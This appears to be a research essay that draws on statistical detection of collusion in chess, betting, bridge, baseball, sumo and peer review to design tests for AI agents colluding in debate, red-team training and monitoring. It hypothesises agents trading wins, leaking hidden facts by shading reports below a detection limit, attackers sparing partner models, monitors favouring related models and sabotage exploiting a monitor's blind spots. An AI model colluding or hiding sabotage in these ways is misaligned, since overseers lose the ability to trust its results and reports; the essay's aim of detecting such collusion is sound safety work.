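Two chess players can help each other without either losing, by agreeing to a draw in advance. Each gets half a point and saves strength for other opponents. Moul and Nye (2009), in *Did the Soviets collude?*, asked whether Soviet players did this at international tournaments between 1940 and 1978 so that one of them would finish first. A test based only on who beats whom would miss such a deal, because two equal players average half a point each whether they arrange a draw or fight it out.

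Counting draws is not enough to show collusion, because evenly matched players often draw anyway. Moul and Nye also had games from Soviet national tournaments, where the players had no foreigners to combine against. If Soviet players drew a lot with each other simply out of caution or long acquaintance, they should have done so at home as well. Moul and Nye conclude that the results fit an arrangement to draw and do not fit honest competition among the Soviets.

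Moul and Nye then simulated the period's five Candidates tournaments, which were its leading international events. Soviet players won all five. They estimate that this had a 60% chance with collusion and a 25% chance without it. The five wins are therefore weak evidence of collusion by themselves. They should raise a 50% prior probability of collusion to only about 71%, since 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25) = 0.71.

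The estimate also depends on the model. WashU's *Soviets had Cold War chess cartel* (2006) describes an earlier version, in which the chance of Soviet players winning every Candidates tournament up to 1963 was more than three in four with collusion and less than one in four without. The draws are stronger evidence of collusion than the wins, because the suspects were very good at chess and could have won without colluding.

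### Bets on Italian football

Fixing a match can leave traces in the betting as well as in the results, because someone who knows the outcome in advance may bet on it. Those bets may be easier to spot than the bad play. In *Integrity at Stake*, Winkelmann, Vienken and colleagues (2026) studied bets placed during 1,097 matches from 2018 to 2021 in Serie B, Italy's second division, which had seen fixing scandals in earlier years. They used data from a large European bookmaker to add up the money staked on each team in each minute.

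They first had to predict ordinary betting. Their model has roughly this form:

log(stake) = known influences + market activity + noise

activity now = 0.985 × activity a minute ago + effect of recent goals and half-time + noise

The known influences include the team's usual popularity, its pre-match chance of winning, the score, red cards and the minute of the match. Market activity stands for the general level of excitement, which nobody can observe directly. Because the factor is 0.985, market activity fades slowly, and about half of an unexplained surge would remain after 46 minutes. Bettors are erratic, so the noise distribution allows for frequent extreme values.

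Winkelmann and colleagues flagged a stake if it was above the 99.8th percentile of what the model predicted for that minute. This gave 195 flags in 174 matches, or about one match in six. The number of flags is no sign of fixing, because a threshold at that level should flag one observation in 500 even if every bet is innocent. In a dataset of this size, chance alone would produce about 400 flags.

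The researchers also checked whether the people who placed the flagged bets seemed to know anything in advance, and found no sign that they did. The odds gave the teams they backed an average winning chance of 23.6%, but only 17.1% of those teams won. Betting the same amount each time would have lost 40% of the money, compared with a bookmaker's normal margin of about 9%. The backed team was also slightly less likely than usual to score in the three minutes after the bet.

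The 20 most extreme stakes may have a more ordinary explanation, which is that single customers placed large bets in round sums. Fourteen of the stakes are close to 51, 77 or 103 in the paper's scaled units, and these amounts are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4, as they could be if the bets were round sums. Winkelmann and colleagues could not check this because they had no data on individual bettors.

No one has confirmed whether any of these matches was fixed, so the method's power and false-alarm rate are unknown. The general approach has some support, since Ötting and colleagues had earlier used bets placed before kick-off to pick out suspicious Serie B matches in seasons with known fixes. But the newer study shows only that the model can find unusual bets.

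In 2016, BuzzFeed News analysed betting on professional tennis, looking for players who kept losing after the odds had moved sharply against them. Injuries can also explain this pattern, since bettors may hear that a player is hurt before the bookmaker does. BuzzFeed News withheld the players' names because the pattern did not prove that anyone had thrown a match, but it released its code and anonymised data, and readers soon worked out who some of the players were. Publishing even an anonymised list of suspects can therefore harm innocent people.

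### Hidden codes in bridge and baseball

Bridge partners may signal to each other through the cards they choose, but not through how they place them on the table. Accusers said that Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, a professional pair, signaled through how they placed the lead, the first card the defending side plays. Under the alleged code, a vertical card meant the player also held the ace, king or queen of that suit, and a horizontal card meant he did not. The code did not apply if he had only one card in the suit. This information helps because a defender who knows where the high cards are can often work out the rest.

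Of 85 leads, 83 matched the code. Boonstra and Meester (2025), in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes*, argue that it is not enough to ask how unlikely this would be for honest players. Unlikely things happen, and the question is which hypothesis explains them best. They compare two. If the players used the code and followed it 90% of the time, the probability of the record is

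0.9⁸³ × 0.1²

If the direction of each card had nothing to do with the hand, then each was horizontal with some fixed but unknown probability *q*. There were 45 horizontal cards and 40 vertical ones, and treating all values of *q* as equally likely gives

∫ *q*⁴⁵ (1 − *q*)⁴⁰ d*q*, from 0 to 1

The first number divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the record is with the code than without it. Boonstra and Meester give it as 4 × 10¹⁹. (Their formula actually yields 4 × 10²⁰ with these numbers, but a factor of ten makes no practical difference here.)

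A likelihood ratio is not yet a probability of guilt. That also depends on how plausible the accusation was to begin with:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The prior odds are also where Boonstra and Meester allow for the fact that accusers may have searched through many codes to find one that fits. Let ψ be the prior probability that the pair cheated in this way, and suppose there are M codes they might have used. The prior odds of this particular code are then

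(ψ / M) / (1 − ψ)

Even if only one pair in a thousand cheats and there are a million codes to choose from, the posterior odds favour the code by about 40 billion to one.

This works because few codes are worth using. There are 2⁸⁵ ways, or about 4 × 10²⁵, to lay 85 cards horizontally or vertically, and someone who has seen the record can always invent a rule that fits it. Most of those rules would be absurdly complicated or would tell the partner something useless, such as who holds the two of clubs. If they were all equally plausible, M would far exceed the likelihood ratio and the evidence would be worthless. Several experts in the case objected that nobody should test a hypothesis on the same data that suggested it. Boonstra and Meester answer that a contrived code gets a tiny prior probability, which cancels out its good fit.

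In January 2018, the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the European Bridge League's ban, ruling that the league had not proved its case. The decision shows that an enormous likelihood ratio may not be enough to punish someone, though it does not refute the statistics.

The argument also has a gap, because the calculation compares the code only with random placement. A player might have an unconscious habit of putting down some cards differently, which would match the code just as well even if the partner never noticed. To distinguish such a habit from collusion, an analyst could test whether the partner defended better when the direction of the card gave useful information. Similarly, if an AI agent's word choice varies with something it is supposed to keep private, that is a possible channel, but it is collusion only if a second agent responds to it.

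Boonstra and Meester also apply their method to baseball. In 2017 the Houston Astros used a camera to read the hand signals that tell the opposing pitcher what to throw. Players then banged on a trash can to warn the batter. Tony Adams, a fan, later used recordings of home games to log the bangs for more than 8,200 pitches. Boonstra and Meester tested a simple code in which a bang means any pitch other than a fastball. In two games against the New York Yankees, 201 of 267 pitches matched this code, and they report a likelihood ratio of 3.4 × 10³⁰.

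Most of that number comes from the assumed baseline rate of banging. Early in the season there were about 1.5 bangs per hundred pitches, so Boonstra and Meester assume that an honest team would bang on at most 10% of pitches. In the Yankees games, the team banged on 32%. If the honest hypothesis allows any rate of banging, as it allows any share of horizontal cards in bridge, the same formula gives a ratio of only about 10⁸. The other factor of 10²² reflects how often the team banged, whether or not the bangs had anything to do with the pitches, so it would disappear if someone had an innocent reason for banging on the can, such as luck.

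A ratio of 10⁸ is still very strong evidence, and it would be higher if the calculation included the timing of the bangs. Major League Baseball also had 68 witnesses and tens of thousands of messages, videos and photographs. Its investigators heard directly how the scheme worked, so the case did not depend on the choice of baseline.

### Reviewers who trade good scores

At large computer science conferences, many researchers both submit papers and review other people's. They can bid for the papers they want to review, and software assigns reviewers based on the bids and how well each paper matches a reviewer's expertise. Members of a reviewer ring bid on each other's papers and give them high scores. Xing and Brian (2026), in *Looking for Bidding Teammates*, found strangers openly recruiting partners for this on WhatsApp, Telegram and X.

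Jecmen and colleagues released simulated bidding data with planted malicious bids, so that anyone testing a detector would know which bids were malicious. According to Xing and Brian, a later study ran standard fraud detectors on these data, and most of the detectors failed once the colluders mixed their dishonest bids with genuine ones on similar topics. Honest specialists also bid on many papers by a small circle of colleagues, so a ring that imitates them is hard to identify.

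Xing and Brian got similar results in their own simulation of a conference. Their most careful colluders hid their bids in this way, spread them around a ring so that no two members favoured each other directly, and manipulated the measure of expertise. No detector scored above 0.322 against them on F1, which combines the share of colluders that a detector catches with the share of its flags that are correct. A detector that caught one in three colluders, and was wrong about two in three of the people it flagged, would score 0.33.

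The harm was also hard to see in the overall results. An arrangement between two people raised a paper's chance of acceptance by 3.2 percentage points. Collusion displaced 70 honest papers, but the average quality of accepted papers changed by only 0.002, so an organiser watching the average would not have noticed the collusion.

Like wrestlers, reviewers who trade favours need a reason to return them. Once a colluder has a partner's paper to review, writing a dishonest review takes effort, risks punishment and does nothing for the colluder's own paper. Xing and Brian show that in a single round a colluder never gains by keeping the bargain, however valuable a publication is. Collusion rings can survive because there is another deadline every few months, and because authors see the reviews of their own papers and can tell who kept their word.

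This suggests that a conference could defend against collusion without a detector by assigning reviewers partly at random. A colluder who never receives the partner's paper may then have broken the deal or just been unlucky. The partner can't tell which, and so has trouble punishing cheats. Xing and Brian cite estimates that this reduces how well reviewers match papers by 5–15%.

Planting rings lets researchers measure missed cases and false alarms, which they could not do with the football data. However, the scores apply only to rings that behave like the planted ones. Real colluders may be clumsier, and some advertise in public. They may also use tricks the researchers didn't think of.

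### Why some tests held up

Making a prediction before looking at the data helps most when there are many patterns to search through, as with the codes in bridge, but it is not enough to prevent a false alarm. Duggan and Levitt used the incentives to predict where fixed bouts should appear, Wolfers did the same for basketball, and in both cases the data matched the prediction.

Comparison groups in which fixing was implausible distinguished the two cases. The excess of wins disappeared among the wrestlers whom insiders called clean, but the lopsided distribution of winning margins remained in basketball games with almost no betting. More data would not have corrected Wolfers's result, because a larger sample only makes a false alarm look more certain when the baseline is wrong.

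Text messages confirmed the cheating in sumo, and witnesses confirmed it in baseball. The basketball prosecutions confirmed that some players shave points, but not the estimate that strong favourites did so in 6% of their games.

Comparison groups should be much easier to obtain with AI agents. An operator can run the same debater against an opponent it has never faced, or give a monitor the same work under another agent's name, as often as the budget allows. Outside confirmation may be harder to get, because tacit collusion leaves no messages for an investigator to recover.

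## Where collusion would pay in debate, red-team training and monitoring

Testing AI agents for collusion the way Duggan and Levitt tested wrestlers requires first working out when the agents would benefit from fixing a contest. In some designs, at least in theory, they would never benefit from it.

### When a fix is worth making

Hori and Iwamoto set out the condition for sumo. One contestant, the buyer, pays the other, the seller, to lose. Suppose both agree that the buyer would win an honest bout with probability p. A fix raises this to 1, so the buyer gains 1 − p of a win and the seller gives up the same amount. Leaving out some detail, the pair come out ahead if

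(1 − p)(A − B) + E > C

Here A is the value to the buyer of winning rather than losing, and B is that value to the seller. E is their combined benefit from not fighting, which in sumo is mostly a lower risk of injury. C is the downside of the deal, including the risk of exposure and punishment and the trouble of raising the money.

In the 1990s, an eighth win was worth $33,000 to a sumo wrestler and an ordinary win $9,000. Two equal wrestlers each have an even chance of winning an honest match, so fixing it gains a buyer who needs his eighth win $16,500 and loses the seller $4,500. Any price between those amounts leaves both better off, and together they gain $12,000 before costs. The highest price in the text messages that police later recovered was about $5,000, just inside this range.

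A wrestler can also buy a win by agreeing to lose a later bout instead of paying cash. Hori and Iwamoto expect this to appeal to wrestlers who find cash hard to raise, are likely to meet the same opponent again, and will need the next win less than this one. Champions have cash and expect to win most of their bouts anyway, so they would rather pay cash. AI agents in a training run usually have nothing to offer each other except results, so they are more likely to trade wins.

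If a contest's payoffs always add up to the same total, fixing it can't make both agents better off than honest play would. Whatever one side gains by winning, the other loses, so A equals B. E must be zero, since a saving for both would raise the total. The left side of the inequality is then zero, and a deal can only leave the pair worse off. Playing many times doesn't help, because the payoffs over the whole series also have a fixed total.

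However, the total value must be constant, not just the total number of wins. Suppose two equally strong agents, Ann and Ben, compete twice. Winning the first contest is worth 10 to Ann and 2 to Ben, and these values are reversed in the second.

| How they play | Ann's expected payoff | Ben's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both contests honest | 5 + 1 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Ben throws the first, Ann throws the second | 10 + 0 = 10 | 0 + 10 = 10 |
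| Ben throws the first, Ann then plays honestly | 10 + 1 = 11 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

Each contest still has one winner and one loser, but it is worth 10 to the pair if the agent who needs the win gets it and 2 otherwise. If every win were worth 10 to whichever agent won, each agent would expect 10 from either honest play or trading wins, so they would have no reason to trade.

The deal requires some trust, since Ann does slightly better by not repaying, but Ben risks little. If r is the chance that Ann repays, Ben expects 10r + 5(1 − r) from throwing the first contest and 6 from fighting it, so he does better by throwing it whenever r is above one in five. Hori and Iwamoto leave broken promises out of their model because a wrestler who broke one would lose the trust of the whole sumo world. AI agents would need some substitute for that kind of reputation, such as a record of how past partners behaved.

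Whether training could teach agents to trade wins depends on how it assigns credit. If it scores each contest separately, an agent that deliberately loses the first gets less reward, and the win it receives in return isn't credited to that loss, so training discourages the trade. If a single training episode covers both contests and rewards the combined score, agents can learn to trade wins without either proposing it.

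### Would capable agents collude?

Irving and colleagues deliberately designed debate so that the two debaters' payoffs always add up to the same total. They also considered debaters that remember earlier debates, and concluded that memory should not change the best strategy, because a debater can do at least as well by treating each debate as separate. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), the debater who defends a claim receives P, the probability that the verifier accepts it, and the opponent receives 1 − P.

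*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a reason for optimism that doesn't depend on zero-sum payoffs. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, a later essay adapted from that report, collusion is easier among a few similar actors who communicate freely, decide repeatedly and can see what the others did. It is also easier if the deal survives a few defectors and everyone knows that these conditions hold. Designers can reverse most of these conditions by using many critics with different training and opposed objectives, restricting who can send messages to whom, and having fixed models make single decisions with no history. Drexler has stressed that the argument does not assume the AI systems have limited intelligence.

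Suppose any one of five critics can expose a false answer, but each has an 80% chance of keeping quiet. The false answer goes unexposed 33% of the time if they decide independently, and 80% of the time if they are copies that all decide alike. Adding critics therefore helps much less if they resemble each other. Debate between two copies of one model lacks most of the protections on Drexler's list, because it has only two actors, they are as similar as possible, and each reads everything the other says.

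The main objection to both arguments is that agents may care about something besides winning. Suppose two agents each want control of a resource, and neither will get it if the operator learns the truth. If their aims were exactly opposed, each would be indifferent between neither getting the resource and tossing a coin for it. But agents whose aims merely differ would both prefer the coin toss, so they would share an interest in keeping the truth from the operator.

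Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, write the payoff of an agent with a hidden aim as its task result plus a weight times that aim. In their example, a debater has to show that a bridge is unsafe, but its hidden aim is to make the judge blame neglected maintenance. It can do both without breaking any rule by picking true evidence that points towards maintenance, and the debate still ends with the right verdict.

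A hidden aim that both debaters share gives them something to trade. Suppose each values keeping a certain fact out of the debate at 0.3 of a win, and one of them must concede to keep it out. Conceding gains that 0.3 but gives up an even chance of winning, worth 0.5, so neither debater would agree to concede every time. But if they take turns conceding, each averages 0.8 per debate instead of 0.5.

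Holland and colleagues also calculate how much information a debater can leak and still win. In the protocol they study, one debater reports a probability for each step of a long computation, and a cross-examiner may challenge any report. The debater shades every report slightly up or down, depending on a hidden fact. If the shading stays below 1/(16d), where d grows with the computation's sensitivity to small errors, the debater's chance of winning hardly changes, but the leaked information grows with the number of rounds times the square of the shading.

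The remedy is to average the errors over the last W rounds, which exposes a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more. With a window of 256 rounds, that limit is 1/(16d). With the check in place, an honest debater defending a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while a debater whose shading exceeds the limit wins less than 1% of the time. However, the cross-examiner has to raise the challenge, and a colluding cross-examiner would not, so the operator would need to run the check independently.

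Copies of one model may not need to communicate to collude. In 2025, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published a sketch of how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. The argument requires that separate runs of the system cannot coordinate, but the institute concedes that they might, because they share the same underlying system and so each could work out what the others would do.

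The constant-sum argument is sound for agents that want only to win. A designer can use it to decide how to reward debaters, but not to establish what they want. Drexler's conditions are more useful because they make collusion harder to arrange regardless of what the agents want. They support using large, varied groups of critics much better than they support two-player debate.

### Debate

Not every debate design keeps the total constant. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had a proposer answer a coding or logic problem and a critic say whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged the answer. The critic was free to agree, and both could win or lose. This avoids forcing a critic to attack a correct answer. But if a developer trained agents on such a rule, a critic that endorsed a wrong answer would share the proposer's reward whenever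 the judge believed them both. (Elasky and colleagues did not train the debaters, so these agents had no chance to learn this.)

In a constant-sum debate, a win can matter more to one debater than to its opponent only if someone uses the result for a further purpose. Suppose a developer has each debater in a pool argue 15 debates and keeps those with at least eight wins. A debater with seven wins before its last debate needs to win it, like a sumo wrestler with seven wins, while an opponent that already has eight will be kept even if it loses. If debaters collude, those with seven wins should win their last debate more often than their usual results predict.

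Debaters might also try harder when they know a result decides their future, for instance by reasoning longer before they speak. A developer can control which debaters know the standings, which economists could not do with wrestlers. If only the debater on the margin knows them, it can try harder, but its opponent has no reason to give way. If only the opponent knows them, any excess of wins for the debater on the margin has to come from the opponent giving way. The developer should still read the transcripts, because a debater that knows the standings can reveal them to the other.

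Repayment would appear as a reversed result when the same pair meet again, as it did in the sumo data. A reversal could also have two innocent explanations. A debater that won by luck will tend to do worse next time, but only down to its usual win rate, whereas repayment should push it below that rate. The pair may also have swapped sides on the same question, in which case the side with the true answer will tend to win both times, so the winner will tend to change. Assigning sides at random removes this second explanation.

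Erasing the debaters' memories between meetings, for a random half of the pairs, would help show whether a reversal depends on earlier meetings. But copies of one model could collude without memory. Each could let its opponent win whenever the opponent needs the win more, assuming the other copy would do the same. Erasing memories would not stop this, so it would still produce excess wins at the threshold.

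A debater can also help its opponent by leaving a flaw unmentioned. One missing objection is weak evidence of collusion, because refuting a single point is enough under Irving and colleagues' rules. An honest debater that has found three flaws may mention only the best one. It is more useful to count the debates that a debater lost without naming any decisive flaw.

Even then, the debater may not have seen the flaw. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairings of debater and judge. In three, the judge sorted right answers from wrong ones better after a debate than after hearing only the proposer, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers). Debate made no difference in the other two, where the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right from wrong, so it had little to add. An outsider who saw only that the critic's objections had no effect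 might have suspected it of holding back.

Removing the rebuttal rounds also made no measurable difference to the judge in any pairing where Elasky and colleagues tried it, so a dull exchange of rebuttals is poor evidence of collusion.

Debaters may also forget how to find flaws. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, lose the ability to point out lies because they no longer need it, and are then easy to beat when one starts lying again. Testers can separate inability from restraint by giving the debater the same answer outside the debate, with no opponent named, and asking for its flaws. If it reliably finds a decisive flaw when alone but omits it against one particular opponent, it is probably holding back. If it also misses the flaw when alone, it may just be a weak critic. (It could be hiding the flaw there too, so testers need a reward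 for finding it.)

UK AISI suggests a related test for what it calls exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reward. For example, a debater might avoid a good counterargument to keep humans from learning about it. The test freezes one debater, Alice, and trains her opponent, Bob, further. If Alice's reward hardly falls, this is some evidence that she was already using her best arguments.

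In the same experiment, a large fall in Alice's reward also means the earlier Bob had left strong objections unused, either on purpose or because he had not trained long enough. A small fall is less conclusive, since Bob might still be holding back. Repeating the training with an unrelated model in Bob's place would reduce that risk.

### Red-team training

Wallace and colleagues describe how OpenAI's GPT-Red earns its reward. The attacker may edit one tool response or a few unprivileged files that the defender will read. Software and AI judges check whether the edit obeys the rules, and an invalid attack earns nothing. The attacker's and defender's rewards are symmetric in many of the chat-based tasks, but usually not in the general procedure, because there the defender has to finish its original task as well as resist the attack.

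Asymmetric rewards give the agents a reason to collude, because both can lose the same contest. Suppose the attacker earns 1 if its attack works, and the defender earns 1 if it both resists and finishes its task. When they fight hard, the attack works 30% of the time, the defender resists and finishes its task 50% of the time, and in the remaining 20% it resists but botches the task. If they stopped fighting and let the attack through 40% of the time, with the defender finishing undisturbed in the other 60%, each would gain an average of 0.1 per contest. Scoring the defender on its task alone would also be a mistake, because both agents would then earn their full reward if the defender obeyed the attacker and still finished the job.

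Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both attacker and defender, keeps the contest itself constant-sum. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) reward the defender for safe answers and give the attacker exactly the opposite amount. They also reward the defender for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, again giving the attacker the opposite amount. Half of the starting prompts are harmless so that the defender can't win by refusing everything.

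Both roles also earn a small reward for following the output format, and the attacker earns one for keeping a harmful prompt harmful or a harmless one harmless. Adding up all the rewards gives

attacker's total + defender's total = format rewards + faithfulness reward

The agents can raise their joint reward by following the instructions, but who wins doesn't affect it. *Learning to Attack and Defend* has a similar structure. On harmful requests, the attacker earns a score between 0 and 1 and the defender earns 1 minus that score, with separate rewards for qualities such as a coherent prompt. But if a stronger attack earns less of one of these separate rewards, the pair earn more in total from a polite, harmless attack.

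If one model plays both roles and their rewards always add up to the same total, a model that cared about that total would be indifferent to which role won, so even a slight outside preference could decide the winner. Liu and colleagues avoid this in training by comparing each role's rewards only with others earned in that role, which they found critical for letting one model learn from opposite signals. This keeps the two roles opposed as far as training can, but it does not control what the model might come to want.

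Liu and colleagues prove that if training reaches an equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt drew an unsafe answer, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender would do better by refusing everything. But they don't prove that training reaches an equilibrium. Two agents that had settled into a truce would not be at one, since the attacker could gain by attacking in earnest.

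As described, neither GPT-Red's nor Self-RedTeam's training loop rewards an agent for doing a favour that its partner returns in a later contest. An incentive to collude could still come from outside the training reward. If a developer releases a defender only when attack success falls below 5%, the attacks that decide whether it passes matter far more than the rest, and an attacker that benefits from the release could hold back on those.

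GPT-Red was probably similar to some of its opponents, because OpenAI started it from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained it against past models up to and including GPT-5.5. It also learned to study each defender's behaviour and tailor its attacks, and an attacker would need much the same skill to recognise a partner. Using many defenders would therefore not by itself prevent favouritism, though none of this is evidence that GPT-Red spared any of them.

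If an attacker deliberately holds back against a partner, its success rate should be lower against that partner than against other defenders of similar strength. Training without collusion can easily produce the same pattern. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders and found that attacks that beat one often failed against others. When they trained only the attacker, it did well mainly against the defender it had trained with.

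An attacker may also stop finding new tactics. *Learning to Attack and Defend* reports that its attackers became less varied as training went on. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% when both sides learned. If the partner learns to block an attacker's only tactic, the attacker's success rate will fall against that partner and stay high against defenders that have never encountered the tactic.

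Self-RedTeam's results show how hard collusion is to identify. The defender's rate of harmless answers against its own attacker settled near 100%. But X-Teaming, an outside method that plans attacks over several turns, still succeeded 62–80% of the time against the three trained models that Liu and colleagues tested, down from 76–88% before training. The training format is a more likely explanation for this gap than the attacker holding back to help the defender. The attacker had only one message per contest, so the defender never trained against anything like X-Teaming. The defenders also improved against two other outside methods, which suggests that the training did make them safer.

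A better test would be to take attacks that the attacker has used successfully on other defenders and replay them on the partner. If they fail, the partner has learned to resist them. If they work, the attacker had effective attacks that it did not use. It may have overlooked them, so this would suggest collusion only if it recurred with this partner and not with others.

GPT-Red's training produces even better evidence for such a test. The attacker can try drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. Wallace and colleagues discard these trial runs when they compute the training result. If a developer kept them, it could check whether the attacker had found a draft that worked and then submitted a weaker one. Because a defender's answers vary, the developer should run both attacks many times before concluding that the draft was stronger.

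Wallace and colleagues have made some of the relevant comparisons. They tested attackers from different stages of training against defenders from different stages, and found that later attackers did better against nearly all the defenders. An attacker that had only learned to cooperate with its current defender would not obviously improve against earlier ones. They also ran a set of human-written attacks on GPT-5.6, which resisted all of them; the one apparent success was a grading error. This makes it less likely that GPT-5.6 looks robust only because GPT-Red held back, though people wrote those attacks for earlier models and might write more effective ones for GPT-5.6.

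Competition can also fail to improve a model even when no competitor is holding back. *Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (2026) compared training with and without a competing adversary. In the first 18 cases, the competitive version seemed about 29% better at retaining its robustness, but this advantage disappeared with more data. Blinded judges split 28 to 29 between the two versions, and 32 to 32 when the adversary grew stronger each round. A lack of benefit from competition therefore doesn't show that the competitors are colluding.

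### Monitoring

A monitor usually has no reward that rises when the monitored agent's falls, so the constant-sum argument doesn't apply. In *The Alignment Waltz*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained one agent to answer users and another to give it feedback, deliberately rewarding both for answers that are safe and don't refuse harmless requests. The feedback agent then has no reason to invent faults. But if the two agents find an unsafe answer that fools whoever scores it, neither gains by reporting it.

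In monitoring, the gain from collusion often depends on a single approval. When Anthropic's monitor flags an attempt to escape a test environment, for example, it ends the task. The monitored agent can therefore lose everything it was working towards if it is flagged, but the monitor loses nothing by wrongly approving an action unless someone finds out.

The inequality shows how much the audit rate matters. Suppose approval is worth 10 to the monitored agent, and the monitor loses 20 if an auditor catches a wrong approval. If the auditor checks 5% of approvals, the monitor's expected loss from a deal is 1, and the pair's expected net gain is 9. If the auditor checks half, the expected loss is 10 and the net gain is zero. Even when audits are rare, the monitored agent needs a way to compensate the monitor, unless the two share an aim. It could do so if they take turns checking each other's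 work, as in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

A colluding monitor might be lenient towards one agent or one model family. The main innocent explanation for such leniency is that similar models make similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that language models acting as judges favour models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes are becoming more alike as they grow more capable.

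With error rates again set at 10% for the author and 5% for the monitor, Gorbett and colleagues' formula for false agreement implies that an honest monitor would accept about 29% of the false claims that a related author makes by mistake, and about 22% of those from an unrelated author. It could therefore miss more mistakes from a related author than from an unrelated one, and far more of both than its overall error rate suggests.

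Testers can check whether a monitor favours a related model by changing the author's name. Suppose the monitor misses 29% of errors in the related model's work. If it still misses 29% when the work carries a stranger's name, the cause is probably in the text, such as a mistake that both models make. If its miss rate falls to 22%, the monitor was responding to the author's name. Testers should also put the related model's name on a stranger's work and see whether the monitor becomes more lenient.

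A monitor may recognise a related model's work by its style, even under a false name. A third model can therefore paraphrase the work first, as the forum post on collusive self-preference proposes, provided that someone checks that the errors survive. Paraphrasing also helps distinguish collusion from self-enhancement bias, a known tendency of AI judges to favour their own output. Elasky and colleagues mention this bias, which might reflect only a preference for familiar prose. Counting the errors a monitor misses, instead of comparing its quality ratings, makes it easier to see whether it has failed at its job.

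An agent may also hide sabotage without the monitor's cooperation. It can look for flaws that it would overlook itself, assuming that a related monitor will overlook them too. In this case, changing the name should make no difference, and the remedy is a monitor with different blind spots.

### What to compare

Nobody appears to have published a sumo-style test, which looks for excess wins on the margin and reversals at the rematch, on records from debate or red-team training. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) comes nearest, suggesting using win rates to check whether a lie detector works. Two equally good liars should each win half their games if both or neither have the detector, but if only one has it, that player should win more. This does not test whether the players are colluding.

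Suitable records should exist, since *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters against each other, and OpenAI has trained GPT-Red on the scale of its largest reinforcement learning runs. For a sumo-style test, the records have to show who won, who met whom, in what order, what each agent knew, and what each result was worth to it. If every win was worth the same to both sides, there are no matches in which one side had more to gain, and the test has to rely on comparisons between partners.

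| Setup | Where a margin could arise | Signature | Innocent explanation | Comparison that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate with selection | A win that decides whether the developer keeps a debater | Excess wins at the selection threshold | More effort when the result matters | Tell only the opponent about the standings |
| Repeated debate | Each debater needs a different win | Reversal at the rematch | Luck evening out, or swapped sides | Assign sides at random, and erase memories for half of the pairs |
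| Debate with a shared outside aim | A fact that both debaters want to hide | Decisive flaws left unmentioned | A weak critic, or one that has forgotten how to find flaws | Ask the same debater for flaws when it is alone, with a reward for finding them |
| Red-team training | A release threshold, or rewards that let both sides lose | Attack success that falls only against the training partner | The partner has learned the attacker's tricks, or the attacker has run out of new ones | Replay on the partner the attacks that worked elsewhere and the drafts that the attacker did not submit |
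| Monitoring | An approval that decides whether a task continues, with few audits | Leniency towards one model family | Correlated errors between similar models | Swap the authors' names on paraphrased work with known errors |

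## How many contests a test needs

The number of contests a test needs depends mostly on how often the agents collude. If a pair fixes half of its contests on the margin, the test needs about 50 of those contests to detect the collusion. If the pair fixes one in fifty, the test needs tens of thousands. An operator can calculate the number in advance and reduce it in ways that economists studying wrestlers could not.

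### When the honest win rate is known

Suppose two debaters are equally strong, and we count only the contests in which one of them is on the margin. If both debate honestly, the debater on the margin wins with probability p₀ = 0.5. If the opponent throws a share f of these contests, the probability rises to p₁ = 0.5 + f/2. In sumo, the excess win rate on the last day was 25 percentage points, which gives f = 50%.

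Over n contests, chance moves the observed win rate around its true value with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A tester who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate flags the pair if its win rate is more than zα = 2.33 standard errors above p₀. To catch colluding pairs 90% of the time, the same threshold has to lie zβ = 1.28 standard errors below p₁. Both conditions hold when

n = (zα√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + zβ√(p₁(1 − p₁)))² / (p₁ − p₀)²

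For f = 50%, the top of the fraction is about 2.95 and the bottom is 0.0625, so the test needs 48 contests. The formula treats the number of wins as continuous; an exact calculation gives 50 contests, and the test raises a flag at 34 or more wins. For f = 10% the formula gives about 1,300 contests, and for f = 2% about 32,500. When f is small, n is roughly 13/f², so if colluders halve the share of contests they fix, the tester needs four times as many contests.

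A sumo wrestler has about 12 last-day bouts on the margin in ten years, so he would need a 40-year career to reach 48. Any particular pair of wrestlers meets in far fewer such bouts. In Duggan and Levitt's whole dataset, the two men in a randomly chosen bout met about ten times, counting bouts of every kind. Duggan and Levitt could therefore test for rigging only by pooling many wrestlers.

The reversal at the rematch is better evidence against the effort explanation, but it can take more contests to detect. If the baseline is a known 50%, the 15-point excess of the 1990s takes about 140 contests to detect, and the ten-point dip at the rematch takes about 320. The three-point dip that Hori and Iwamoto estimated for 2000 to 2011 would take about 3,600.

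### When the baseline is an estimate

Monitors have no natural 50% baseline. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of planted errors in other model families' work but only 80% in work from its own family. The tester has to estimate both rates, and chance affects both. The number of errors needed in each group is

n = (zα√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + zβ√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p̄ is the average of the two rates, here 0.85. This gives (2.33 × 0.505 + 1.28 × 0.5)² / 0.01, or about 330 planted errors in each group.

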